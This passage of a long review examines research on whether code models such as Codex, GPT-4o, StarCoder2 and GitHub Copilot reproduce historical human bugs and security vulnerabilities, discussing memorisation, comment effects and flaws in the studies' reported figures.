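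The SStuB results don't include the same test on lines that people got right. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* includes such a control for a different set of Java bugs. Without this control, the SStuB results can be used to compare models at places where people went wrong, but they can't show how often a model introduces a bug in ordinary work.

The dataset also contains only mistakes that programmers committed to the project and someone later noticed, so it excludes typos that the programmer fixed right away. The remaining bugs looked plausible enough to get past the programmer, and a line that looks plausible to a programmer is often a likely continuation for a model.

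Jesse and colleagues found that the human bugs Codex reproduced had stayed in their projects for a median of 265 commits (saved changes) before somebody fixed them. The median was 106 where Codex wrote the fix and 121 where it wrote neither the bug nor the fix. The researchers worry that bugs written by Codex may therefore take longer to fix, but nobody measured how long Codex's own bugs last. The longer lifetimes of the human bugs may mean that Codex tends to repeat mistakes people overlook, or that long-lived bugs had more time to spread into its training data.

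### Comments that describe the answer

Jesse's team tested whether short explanatory comments help. They had another model, CodeTrans, write a comment for the target statement and the code around it, then placed the comment just above that code in the prompt. CodeTrans received the fixed statement in one version of the experiment and the buggy statement in the other. The table gives the numbers of bugs and fixes and their ratio.

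| Model | No comment | Comment written from the fix | Comment written from the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder, 160 million | 3,429 / 1,635 (2.10) | 3,002 / 1,785 (1.68) | 3,488 / 1,398 (2.49) |
| PolyCoder, 2.6 billion | 3,924 / 2,096 (1.87) | 3,517 / 2,419 (1.45) | 4,158 / 1,951 (2.13) |
| CodeGen, 350 million | 3,709 / 1,911 (1.94) | 3,282 / 2,167 (1.51) | 3,819 / 1,733 (2.20) |
| CodeGen, 16 billion | 4,299 / 3,296 (1.30) | 3,540 / 3,215 (1.10) | 4,204 / 2,738 (1.54) |
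| Codex Cushman | 3,775 / 1,833 (2.06) | 4,575 / 4,162 (1.10) | 5,286 / 2,968 (1.78) |
| Codex Davinci | 4,452 / 2,267 (1.96) | 5,329 / 5,149 (1.03) | 6,072 / 3,880 (1.56) |

With comments written from the fix, Davinci produced more than twice as many fixes, and its ratio fell to 1.03. Jesse and colleagues take this as a reason for programmers to comment their code. But CodeTrans wrote those comments from the fixed code, so they could reveal the fix. If the bug is a missing check for an empty list, a comment written from the fixed line may well mention the check, but a programmer who is about to forget the check would not write that comment.

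Comments written from the bug are closer to what such a programmer would write. By Jesse and colleagues' own counts, Davinci wrote 1,620 more bugs with these comments than without them, an increase of 36%. This contradicts their conclusion that "Misleading comments still condition Codex to produce less SStuBs". Davinci also wrote 1,613 more fixes. Adding nearly equal numbers to bugs and fixes moves their ratio towards 1, so Davinci's ratio of bugs to fixes fell to 1.56 even though it reproduced more bugs.

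This is probably because the bug and the fix are nearly the same statement. From a comment on either one, the model can roughly predict what comes next, such as a call that sets a colour. This makes it more likely to generate either version, and the share of Davinci's outputs that matched one or the other rose from 40% to 59%.

The other two families did worse with comments written from the bug. Their ratios rose by 13% to 19%, mostly because they wrote fewer fixes. Jesse and colleagues suggest that models with less capacity are easier to mislead, but something specific to Codex seems a better explanation. The largest CodeGen was misled about as much as the smaller models, even though it is probably bigger than Cushman, which was not misled.

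Jesse's team also tried more explicit prompts with Davinci. When the prompt hinted that there was a bug to avoid, Davinci produced 6,228 bugs and 4,814 fixes. When the prompt included both the bug and its fix, Davinci produced 6,565 bugs and 6,055 fixes, so bugs still outnumbered fixes. Showing a model the mistake gives it another chance to copy that mistake, much as Codex copied irrelevant lines from its prompt in Jones and Steinhardt's tests.

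Later experiments support the view that a comment helps because of the information in it. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, gave four weak models comments that stronger models had written for programming-contest problems. Comments from solutions that passed the tests raised the weak models' pass rate by 17 percentage points on average. They then had a model add one error to each comment, such as naming the wrong algorithm, while keeping its length and tone, and the gain disappeared. Qwen3-8B solved 54% of the problems without a comment, 71% with the correct comment and 48% with the altered one. Comments about a different problem lowered the pass rate by 21 points on average.

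Pan's team found a weaker effect in Java, on 130 tasks that each required writing a complete class in a real project. Across the four models, correct comments turned 41 failures into passes and 16 passes into failures. The weak models gained little from writing their own comments. Only Qwen3-8B reliably improved on the contest problems, by 4 points, whereas correct comments from stronger models had added 18.

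In *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, Vitale, Scalabrino and Guglielmi (2026) fine-tuned two small models to repair buggy Java methods, adding comments that GPT-3.5 had written from the repaired versions. With comments in both training and testing, the share of exact repairs rose from 3.3% to 9.8% for one model and from 5.6% to 12.8% for the other. The researchers acknowledge that the comments leak information about the fix, and that nobody could use the method as it stands because writing the comments requires the repaired code.

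Comments can also do harm if they contain faulty code. In *Comment Traps* (2025), GitHub Copilot and the code editor Cursor wrote more defective code when the file contained commented-out defective code. Telling the tools to ignore it reduced the defects by at most 22%.

### Which version was in the training data

A model that writes a known bug may have memorised that exact line. Jesse's team could not check this. They guessed that the models had mostly trained on the fixed versions, because programmers had fixed all the bugs by February 2019 and OpenAI collected the Codex data in 2020 or later.

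Al-Kaswan and colleagues took the same 16,899 pairs and looked up both versions in the Stack v2, the public collection used to train the StarCoder2 models. This check is rarely possible. Of the 50 best code models on one leaderboard in October 2025, only two had public training data, and both were versions of StarCoder2. For other models, researchers have to rely on indirect signs. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (2024), for example, used whether a model assigns unusually high probabilities to the text of a benchmark.

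The full Stack v2 takes up 68 terabytes, so searching it for every line would be slow. Al-Kaswan and colleagues instead searched a 90-gigabyte index of the kind that Marone and Van Durme developed in *Data Portraits* (2023). A program builds the index by cutting each training file into consecutive pieces of 50 characters. Hash functions convert each piece into several positions in a long row of bits, and the program sets those bits to 1. To look up a line of code, the program moves a 50-character window along the line and checks whether all the bits for that window are 1.

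Unrelated pieces sometimes set the same bits, which causes a false match about once in a thousand lookups. A short line can also be missed if it is split between two pieces. Any stretch of 99 characters contains at least one whole piece, so the researchers extended shorter statements to 99 characters with the surrounding code. Fifty characters are usually enough to identify a text. In a large sample of another collection, Marone and Van Durme found that only 1.6% of 50-character sequences appeared more than once, compared with 79% of 10-character sequences.

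With the extra context, the matching piece may cover only about half of a short statement. If the bug and the fix differ in the other half, the test gives the same result for both, even if only one of them was in the data. Some pairs in the "both" group below may therefore belong in one of the "only" groups.

| In the Stack v2 | Pairs | Share | Average number of commits until the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
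| Neither version | 11,286 | 67% | 4,735 |
| Both versions | 2,169 | 13% | 9,328 |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 14% | 6,373 |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 7% | 14,152 |

Jesse's guess holds for the Stack v2, where the fix alone appeared twice as often as the bug alone. Bugs that appeared without their fixes had survived about three times as long as bugs from pairs where neither the bug nor the fix appeared. This fits the idea that long-lived bugs have more time to spread into other copies of the code, including the outdated copies that Jahanshahi and Mockus counted.

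### Bugs came out ahead in every group

Al-Kaswan and colleagues then had the models complete the code at a temperature of 0.8. They tested three sizes of StarCoder2 and two other small models, Mellum-4B and SmolLM3, whose training data also included code from the Stack v2. For each pair they recorded whether its five completions included the bug, the fix, both or neither.

In all four groups, the models produced only the bug clearly more often than only the fix. The models reproduced bugs most often when the training data contained the bug but not the fix, and least often when it contained neither. Having only the fix in the data had a much smaller effect on fixes, slightly raising the number from StarCoder2 and hardly changing the number from SmolLM3.

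Memorising particular lines can explain only part of the copying. Two thirds of the pairs had neither version in the data, and on those pairs too the models wrote the human bug more often than the fix. They must have made the same mistake by predicting what usually follows similar code. The lookup would miss near-copies with a renamed variable, though, so the models may have seen some of these lines in almost the same form.

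The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of exposure, because the groups differ in other ways. The bugs that were in the data without their fixes had gone unnoticed for longest. They may look more natural than the others, so a model might repeat them more often even if it had never trained on them. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model on data that differs only in whether it contains the bugs or their fixes.

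StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters behaved much alike, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that size alone may not overcome biases in the training data. The ratio did fall with size in CodeGen, but the largest CodeGen model is about 46 times the size of the smallest, while the StarCoder2 models span a factor of five. Most of the fall in CodeGen also came among the smaller models. The ratio dropped by 0.45 between 350 million and 2 billion parameters, and by only 0.19 between 2 billion and 16 billion. An improvement in StarCoder2 between 3 and 15 billion parameters could easily be too small to notice. The high temperature may also have hidden a difference.

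### Does the model "know" the fix?

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also compared the probabilities the models gave to the buggy and fixed versions. Each token in a statement has its own probability, and there are several ways to combine these into one score. The minimum probability is that of the least likely token. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a lower perplexity means the tokens were more likely on average. The table shows how often each measure favoured the fix for the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2 model.

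| In the training data | Minimum probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fix | 68% | 62% |
| Both versions | 73% | 51% |
| Neither version | 76% | 57% |
| Only the bug | 78% | 44% |

By the first measure, the fix scores much better than the bug in every group. Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that the model assigns the fix a higher probability, but that sampling can still produce the bug.

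The results don't support this well. If the minimum probability reflected knowledge of the correct line, training on that line should raise it. Instead, the measure favoured the fix least often when only the fix was in the training data, and most often when only the bug was. Perplexity changed as one would expect from exposure, favouring the fix in 62% of pairs when the model had trained on the fix alone, and the bug in 56% when it had trained on the bug alone. SmolLM3 showed the same reversal. For Mellum-4B, the paper reports that perplexity favoured the fix in 58% of pairs even when only the bug was in the training data. But it gives 47% for the geometric mean, which must always agree with perplexity, so one of these figures is probably a copying error.

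The minimum probability is also a poor guide to what a model will write. At a temperature of 1, the chance of writing a statement is the product of all its token probabilities. Suppose the last three tokens of the bug have probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.1, and those of the fix have 0.3 each. The fix has the higher minimum, 0.3 against 0.1, but the product is 0.054 for the bug and 0.027 for the fix. The model therefore writes the bug twice as often, and the higher minimum is not evidence that it favours the fix as a whole statement.

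Length can have the same effect. Fixes tend to be a little longer than bugs, and each extra token lowers the probability of the whole statement. If the tokens in both versions have a geometric mean probability of 0.8, a 10-token bug is about 1.6 times as likely as a 12-token fix. This may be why the models wrote more bugs than fixes even in the group with neither version in the data, where the fix had slightly lower perplexity.

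Ties are another possible weakness. The bug and the fix usually begin with the same tokens, which have the same probabilities in both. If the least likely token is among them, the two minimums are equal, and the comparison doesn't show which version the model favours. This could happen often. For bugs that consist of a wrong number, Mellum-4B's results cover 118 pairs by the geometric mean but only 35 by the minimum probability, perhaps because the researchers left out ties.

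A weaker version of the claim is still plausible, because the least likely token in a buggy statement tends to be less likely than the least likely token in its fix. Ray et al. and Dinh et al. found a similar signal in buggy lines. A tool could use this signal to choose between several completions, as Al-Kaswan et al. suggest.

### Numbers and operators

The effect of exposure depends on the type of bug. When the bug was a wrong operator between two values, such as "<" instead of "<=", all the models gave the fix a higher score than the bug on both minimum probability and geometric mean, whichever version was in the training data.

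When the bug was a wrong number, Mellum-4B's preference closely followed its training data. By the geometric mean, it favoured the correct number in 87 of 118 pairs when only the fix was in the data, but in only 56 of 158 when only the bug was. A plausible reason is that a model can learn which operator belongs in a loop from millions of other programs, but can often only memorise whether a particular project waits 30 or 60 seconds before giving up.

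In a smaller group of bugs, the programmer got an operator on a single value wrong, typically by forgetting the "!" that means "not". Even when only the fix was in the data, the models tended to favour the buggy version, as Mellum-4B did in 18 of 23 pairs. Conditions without a "!" are probably more common, in which case a few examples of the correct line would do little to change the prediction.

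## Historical bugs in Defects4J: why GPT-4o repeated so many

The models in the SStuB tests were old or small. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues ran a similar test on three of OpenAI's chat models and four open models. They used bugs from Defects4J, a collection drawn from open-source Java projects. It was released in 2014 and is now one of the most common tests for automatic repair tools. GPT-4o repeated the human bug word for word in 27.84% of cases, more often than any other model in the study, and wrote the exact fix in 27.66%.

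### One line, five outcomes

Guo and colleagues used 546 defects whose fixes change existing lines, leaving out fixes that only add or delete code. They gave each model the code above the faulty line and scored the first line it wrote. In one example, the programmer had set `iterator2` to `p1.getPathIterator(null)` instead of `p2.getPathIterator(null)`, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake.

The score compares the model's line with both the bug and the fix. It averages two measures of similarity between 0 and 1, one based on the longest sequence of characters that both lines contain in the same order, the other on how many edits turn one line into the other. The p1 and p2 expressions have 24 characters and differ in one, so both measures give 23/24, or 0.96. Each line then falls into one of five classes:

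- **Bug-identical:** the same as the human bug.
- **Correct-identical:** the same as the human fix.
- **Bug-close:** more similar to the bug than to the fix.
- **Correct-close:** more similar to the fix than to the bug.
- **Non-compliant:** a similarity below 0.4 to both.

The two "close" classes measure textual similarity, and nobody ran the code. A line that used p2 but called the wrong method could count as correct-close and still fail. Ten volunteers agreed with the automatic labels in 84% of 300 cases, but in only 74% of the correct-close ones. The study's figures for exact copies are therefore good, but it doesn't provide an overall flaw rate.

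As a control, the researchers also had the models complete 546 ordinary lines, usually from the same files as the buggy lines and with the same kind of statement, such as an "if".

### More of both versions

The table gives percentages of the 546 lines, except for the ratio.

| Model | Exact fix | Exact bug | Bug/fix ratio | Close to fix | Close to bug | Unlike both | Ordinary lines, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
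| GPT-4o | 27.7 | 27.8 | 1.01 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 33.9 | 33.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 | 0.73 | 18.5 | 15.9 | 26.0 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 0.88 | 19.6 | 17.4 | 39.9 | 29.9 |
| CodeLlama, 13 billion | 10.4 | 7.7 | 0.74 | 13.9 | 19.2 | 48.7 | 26.0 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 6.2 | 3.3 | 0.53 | 16.1 | 18.7 | 55.7 | 18.5 |
| StarCoder2, 15 billion | 5.7 | 4.9 | 0.87 | 11.7 | 16.1 | 61.0 | 15.6 |
| CodeGen, 350 million | 5.5 | 4.8 | 0.87 | 17.8 | 21.8 | 50.2 | 16.7 |

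Models that exactly reproduced more human fixes generally also exactly reproduced more human bugs. GPT-4o reproduced five times as many fixes as CodeGen and almost six times as many bugs, so its ratio of bugs to fixes was only slightly higher, at 1.01 compared with 0.87.

Capability is only loosely linked to how many bugs a model repeats, though. GPT-4 is better at programming than GPT-3.5 but repeated fewer bugs. StarCoder2 has about 43 times as many parameters as CodeGen but did no better on ordinary lines, so the test probably underestimates some models.

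Guo and colleagues emphasise that 82.61% of GPT-4o's buggy completions were identical to the historical bug. But 85% of its correct completions were also identical to the historical fix, so the first figure doesn't suggest a special weakness for old bugs. For GPT-4, both shares were about 38%.

All the models reproduced ordinary lines more often than they reproduced the fixes at buggy places. GPT-4, for example, exactly matched 29.9% of the ordinary lines and 12.3% of the fixes. But it wrote either the bug or the fix at 23.1% of the buggy places, so it was only somewhat worse at predicting what a person had typed there, and nearly half of those matches were the bug. As with the SStuBs, the dataset contains only places where a programmer went wrong, so these rates don't apply to ordinary programming.

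CodeGen with 350 million parameters wrote nearly twice as many bugs as fixes on the SStuBs, but slightly fewer bugs than fixes on Defects4J, possibly because the Defects4J bugs are old and famous, so most public copies of the code may contain the fix. The scoring also differs, since Jesse's team required a whole statement and Guo's team required only one line.

### Figures that don't match the tables

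The study's main table doesn't support its most quoted result, that 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to historical ones. The seven models' shares average about 37%, and pooling all their completions gives 415 exact copies among 1,043 buggy lines, or about 40%. Guo and colleagues also write at one point that nearly 28% of GPT-4o's bugs were copies, but 27.84% is the share of copies among all its completions.

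The breakdown by statement type in *LLMs are Bug Replicators* has a larger discrepancy. Its entries for GPT-4o add up to 103 correct and 94 buggy lines, whereas the main table has 177 and 184. This makes it hard to rely on the paper's finding that models did worst on method calls, where they wrote about twice as many buggy lines as correct ones. That finding is also based on only about 30 lines across all seven models. The publication index dblp lists the paper only as a 2025 preprint.

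### Had GPT-4o memorised the benchmark?

Guo and colleagues treat exact matches as a sign that a model memorised the line. A single match is weak evidence of memorisation, because many lines are easy to guess and Al-Kaswan and colleagues found models repeating human bugs that were not in their training data. But Defects4J is unusually likely to be in a model's training data.

Ramos, Canelas and colleagues tested whether models had memorized benchmarks such as Defects4J in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (2024). They found 80% of the projects in Defects4J in The Stack, a public collection of training code. They then gave nine open models parts of the repaired files and checked how often the models predicted the next five tokens exactly. CodeGen with 6 billion parameters got 82% right on Defects4J and 48% on Java projects from 2024. It also completed one of the fixes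 word for word, including the programmer's comments. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had a much smaller gap, with 51% on Defects4J and 41% on the 2024 projects.

Larger models generally scored higher in this test. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 7 points higher than the 8-billion version on Defects4J and 3 points higher on the new Java projects. Some of the gain probably comes from predicting unfamiliar code better, and the rest could come from memorisation.

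These scores can't show whether a model memorised the bug or the fix. Ramos and colleagues used only the repaired files, and a buggy file usually differs from its repaired version in just a few lines, so a model that had memorised either would score well.

The evidence on whether GPT-4o memorised Defects4J is only indirect, because OpenAI publishes neither the model's training data nor its parameters. In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) rewrote buggy functions without changing their behaviour, for example by renaming variables or turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop. A model that had memorised the original functions should repair fewer of the rewritten ones. On Defects4J, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 65.9% to 61.9%, and that of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 fell from 77.3% to 72.4%. On GitBug-Java,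 a set of bugs from 2023, neither model did significantly worse.

That drop may overstate the effect of memorisation. The researchers counted only bugs that a model had repaired at least once in ten attempts on the original code. Some of those repairs were lucky, so the success rate would also have fallen in a second round on the same code. The result for GitBug-Java is uncertain too, because it rests on only 17 bugs for GPT-4o and 37 for Claude. The open models provide better evidence of memorisation, because their success tended to fall more on code that had been more predictable to them.

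*Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about Defects4J. The study renamed more and more variables and measured the largest drop in performance between consecutive steps. Eight open models were less sensitive to this on Defects4J than on other repair benchmarks. They were most sensitive on ConDefects, a newer dataset designed to avoid leaked bugs. If sensitivity measured memorisation, the models would have memorised the newer bugs more than the famous ones, which is hard to believe. The paper itself suggests that a model may have seen many slightly different copies of Defects4J and so learned to tolerate small changes without understanding the code.

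### The same test on newer bugs

The best evidence that memorisation inflated GPT-4o's result comes from Guo's second experiment. The researchers repeated the test with GPT-4o and Gemma on ConDefects, whose faults date from October 2021 to September 2023.

| Model | Defects4J, exact fix | Defects4J, exact bug | ConDefects, exact fix | ConDefects, exact bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.7% | 27.8% | 11.2% | 6.2% |
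| Gemma, 7 billion | 6.2% | 3.3% | 7.6% | 5.9% |

GPT-4o's rate of exact bugs fell by more than three quarters from Defects4J to ConDefects. Gemma matched both the buggy and fixed versions more often on ConDefects, so the new lines weren't simply harder to match. GPT-4o repeated eight times as many bugs as Gemma on Defects4J, but on ConDefects it repeated about the same number and wrote 46% more fixes. Its bug/fix ratio fell from 1.01 to 0.55.

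Guo and colleagues nevertheless describe the two experiments as consistent. When they include near misses, GPT-4o still wrote about as many buggy lines as correct ones (567 against 542). But word-for-word copying depended more on the dataset than on the model. GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, so it may also have included some of the ConDefects bugs.

Memorised files don't fully explain the Defects4J result. GPT-4o reproduced either the known bug or its fix at 55.5% of the buggy places, but got only 33.5% of the ordinary lines right, fewer than GPT-3.5. A model that had memorised the files should have done equally well on the ordinary lines. GPT-4o may have learned the bugs and fixes from other sources. De Koning and colleagues point out that bug fixes also appear in blogs, academic papers and other projects.

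Something may also have gone wrong in the processing of GPT-4o's answers. In the breakdown by statement type, 426 of its 546 lines fall under "other", compared with 70 for GPT-3.5. When the researchers scored two lines instead of one at a temperature of 0.7, the number of GPT-4o's completions that resembled either version fell from 361 to 273, while it rose for all six other models. A model that had memorised the code should be able to reproduce the second line easily. GPT-4o probably did memorise some of these bugs, but these irregularities make the exact figure of 27.84% less certain.

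### Reasoning, voting and self-selection

Guo and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. It wrote the exact fix in 13.9% of cases and the exact bug in 11.9%, rates similar to GPT-4's. Reasoning may help little here because the code above the line often doesn't show what the programmer meant.

Changing the temperature didn't help either. Among GPT-4o's lines that resembled either the buggy or the fixed version, between 48% and 57% resembled the fix at every temperature from 0.1 to 1.6, with no clear trend. This fits the theory that a low temperature removes bugs in some places and makes them more likely in others.

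The researchers then tried three ways of choosing among several completions. In majority voting, a program picks the line most similar to all the others. In self-selection, a language model reads the candidates and picks the best. The third method used a small model that they had trained on 103,585 bug fixes to recognise faulty lines. When the candidates came from the seven different models, these were the averages over all temperatures:

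| Method | Correct lines out of 546 | Correct share of lines resembling the bug or the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 166 | 51.0% |
| Self-selection | 149 | 48.9% |
| Trained selector | 114 | 47.5% |

GPT-4o alone averaged 182 correct lines. Guo and colleagues also report a best result of 57.5% when GPT-3.5 selects from its own answers, but their table gives 50.7%.

Voting among a model's answers at different temperatures removed odd lines that resembled neither the correct nor the buggy version. StarCoder2 wrote 104 correct and 106 buggy lines at a temperature of 0.7, and 126 correct and 141 buggy lines with voting.

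Voting barely changes the balance between bugs and fixes because it makes bugs more common in some places and less common in others. Suppose a model writes the bug 60% of the time at one place and 40% of the time at another, and otherwise writes the fix. With a majority vote among five answers, those rates become 68% and 32%, but their average stays at 50%.

Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice tests, and that more accurate models do so more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that errors become more alike as capability rises. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at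 least one of the models was right.

In programming, too, the right answer is often among the candidates. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, combined up to ten models on Defects4J and two other benchmarks. Together, the models could solve up to 83% more problems than the best one alone. Choosing the most typical answers favoured common mistakes, which the researchers call a "popularity trap", while choosing answers that differed from one another achieved up to 95% of the possible gain. But this method relies on tests to find a working answer among several candidates, and an autocomplete tool that suggests a single line in a half-written file usually has no such test.

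### What models of 2026 remember

No study appears to have repeated Guo's test on models from 2026. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from public Python projects, most of them real bugs with known fixes. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three newer models for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they remembered.

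All three models could recite parts of the benchmark. Given a short piece of a task description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix exactly. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted four lines of code that a fix had removed, along with the comment above them. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's number, recited the old and new versions of a rule for checking usernames. The old rule ended in "$", so it accepted usernames ending in a line break, and the fix replaced the "$" with "\Z".

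In these examples, Claude and Gemini had memorised the human's faulty line and correctly identified it as the one that needed to change. A model that knows this could avoid the bug, but OpenAI tested only recall, not which version the models would write when continuing the file. It also published selected examples without saying how often each model succeeded. On the newer SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases, and no model recited a complete fix.

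## GitHub Copilot at the places where people wrote vulnerabilities

The same question arises for vulnerabilities. Researchers began checking Copilot's code for them soon after GitHub released a preview in June 2021.

For *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues wrote 89 short, unfinished programs. Each stopped at a point where a careless continuation would contain a particular weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of types of security weakness. Copilot offered up to 25 completions for each. After the researchers removed duplicates and code that didn't compile, about 40% of the remaining 1,689 programs were vulnerable. In the main set of scenarios, the rate was 50% for C and 38% for Python. For Verilog, a language for designing chips, it was 28%.

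The researchers checked many of the programs with CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, and the rest by hand. They looked only for the weakness each scenario was about and didn't test whether the programs worked.

The 40% flaw rate comes from situations the researchers chose because they were risky, so it doesn't measure how often Copilot's everyday code is vulnerable. It also doesn't measure how often Copilot copies human bugs, because no programmers had completed the same 89 programs. In one scenario, all 24 of Copilot's C programs used newly allocated memory without checking that the allocation had succeeded. Plenty of C programmers probably skip that check too, but without a figure for them, we can't tell whether Copilot did better, worse or the same.

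### The author's name and the function above

Pearce and colleagues also made 16 small changes to one prompt, which asked for a Python function to remove an email address from a database. The risk was SQL injection, where an attacker inserts database commands into the input. These are some of the results:

| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 | 24% |
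| Names Andrey Petrov, lead author of a very popular Python library, as the author | 4 of 25 | 16% |
| Names Hammond Pearce as the author | 11 of 24 | 46% |
| Misspells words in names and comments | 13 of 23 | 57% |
| Asks for the task "in a secure manner" | 10 of 25 | 40% |
| Adds a secure database function above | 0 of 18 | 0% |
| Adds a vulnerable database function above | 17 of 18 | 94% |

The effect of the author's name would fit the idea that Copilot imitates the kind of programmer whose code it is continuing, but it may well be chance. Of the programs from the 15 prompts without an added function, 36% were vulnerable. If those prompts were equally risky, differences between them at least as large as those observed would have a probability of about 0.18, by a chi-square test on the published counts. The unchanged prompt may have produced fewer vulnerable programs by chance, which would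 also explain why asking for security seemed to make the code less secure.

The two added functions had a much larger effect, too large to be due to chance. As with Codex after buggy examples, insecure code in the prompt led to more insecure code, but here Copilot could also adapt the vulnerable query right above.

### Putting Copilot where a person went wrong

Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, made the missing comparison between Copilot and human programmers. They started from Big-Vul, a dataset of publicly reported vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, and kept those that a programmer had fixed by changing one block of code in one file. Starting with the newest, they collected 153 cases from 2017 to 2019.

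For each case, the study took the last version of the file before the fix and deleted the vulnerable lines and everything after them. Copilot continued from there, and the study kept its first suggestion that contained code. This only approximates the code the programmer had when making the mistake, because the earlier code in the file may have changed since then.

The researchers first counted exact matches. Three graduate students with experience in C and C++ then compared the remaining outputs with the vulnerable and fixed versions, without knowing which was which. An output changed category if at least two of them agreed.

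| | Human vulnerability | Human fix | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches only | 35 (22.9%) | 31 (20.3%) | 87 (56.8%) |
| After the students' review | 51 (33.3%) | 39 (25.5%) | 63 (41.2%) |

The bug/fix ratio was 1.13 for exact matches and 1.31 (51 to 39) after the review. With so few cases, a model equally likely to write either version could easily have produced the 51 to 39 split by chance.

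Copilot repeated only a third of the developers' vulnerabilities, and Asare and colleagues conclude from this that it is not as bad as human developers. But as with the SStuBs, the study includes only places where the developers made a mistake, so their own rate is 100% by design. A second programmer would also have avoided many of the vulnerabilities. The study has no control group of secure code. Nobody checked whether the 63 outputs that matched neither the vulnerable code nor its fix were vulnerable, so Copilot's overall flaw rate at these places could be anywhere from about a third to well over half.

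### A check that Copilot added, and one it left out

One case comes from code for near-field communication, the short-range radio in phones and bank cards. A function receives a message that should contain a device number and a target number. The programmer returned an error if the device number was missing but forgot to check for the target number. If the target number was missing, the program could try to read from a null pointer, an address that points to nothing, and crash. The fix added a check for the target number to the same "if" statement.

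The prompt stopped right after the word "if", and Copilot wrote both checks, exactly as in the fix. The function had just declared two variables named `device_idx` and `target_idx`, which made the checks easier to predict. Copilot may also have trained on the repaired file.

In another case, the programmer had left out a line that picks a processor from a given set. The prompt stopped where that line belonged, and Copilot went on to the next step, as the programmer had. When the vulnerability is a missing line, Copilot can repeat it by continuing to the next step, but it can match the fix only by adding a line that the code above may not call for.

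This second case is an example of improper input validation (CWE-20), the type Copilot repeated most and for which it never wrote the fix. The least repeated types were null pointers (CWE-476) and integer overflow (CWE-190), where a number grows too large for its variable. For both, Copilot wrote two vulnerabilities for every three fixes. Asare and colleagues suggest that Copilot does better where a flaw is easy to avoid.

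The counts for individual vulnerability types are tiny, since a type needed only three matches to be included. Counts for broader groups are a little more reliable. In the group that covers failures to check or clean up data, Copilot repeated 10 vulnerabilities and wrote no fixes. Across all the other groups, it repeated 41 and fixed 39, so most of the imbalance comes from that group of data-handling failures.

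### Had Copilot seen these files?

Nobody outside GitHub and OpenAI could check whether Copilot's training data included these files. Asare and colleagues doubt that memorisation explains the matches, because GitHub had reported that Copilot copies long passages from its training data only about 1% of the time. That figure is weak evidence here because it covers suggestions in general. These prompts were the opening parts of public files, which are far more likely to make a model reproduce the rest.

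The results by year are slightly better evidence against memorised fixes. Copilot wrote the fix in 8 of 51 cases from 2017 and 13 of 32 from 2019, while the share of cases in which it repeated the vulnerability stayed between 31% and 34%. If Copilot had mainly been reproducing memorised fixes, it should have written the older ones more often, because they had been public for longer.

### A newer version of Copilot

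In *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023) used a later version of Copilot to repeat the 29 Python scenarios from the main part of Pearce's study. They report that the share of vulnerable programs fell from 36.54% to 27.25%.

The first figure appears to contain a copying error. For a scenario about connecting to a database, the replication lists the original study's count of vulnerable programs as one, but Pearce and colleagues counted 11. Their own figure for Python was 38.35%, so the fall was slightly larger than reported in the replication. If every scenario counts equally, regardless of how many programs Copilot produced for it, the fall is larger still, from 41% to 21%.

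The average combines large changes in both directions. In the three scenarios about storing passwords, the number of vulnerable programs fell from 40 of 61 to 3 of 46, although most programs in one of those scenarios contained errors and the researchers counted these as not vulnerable. Three other scenarios involved reading YAML, a text format for data. Python's YAML library has both a safe function and an unsafe one for loading untrusted data, and the number of vulnerable programs in these scenarios rose from 20 of 68 to 35 of 57.

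Testing a new version of Copilot shows what users now get, but not whether a more capable model writes fewer vulnerabilities, because Copilot includes more than the model. In February 2023, GitHub announced a filter in Copilot that targets common insecure patterns, including hard-coded passwords. Majdinasab and colleagues later found no hard-coded passwords, compared with 23 in the original study. The filter could have caused this drop even if the model hadn't changed.

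The measurement had changed too. Majdinasab's team used a newer version of CodeQL in their replication, and it couldn't run the original checks for four of the scenarios. Without those four, the share of vulnerable programs fell only from 38% to 31%. The team also removed duplicates more strictly, which changes the totals. Neither study tested whether the programs worked, so they provide no measure of capability to compare with the change in security.

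### The same kind of test on current assistants

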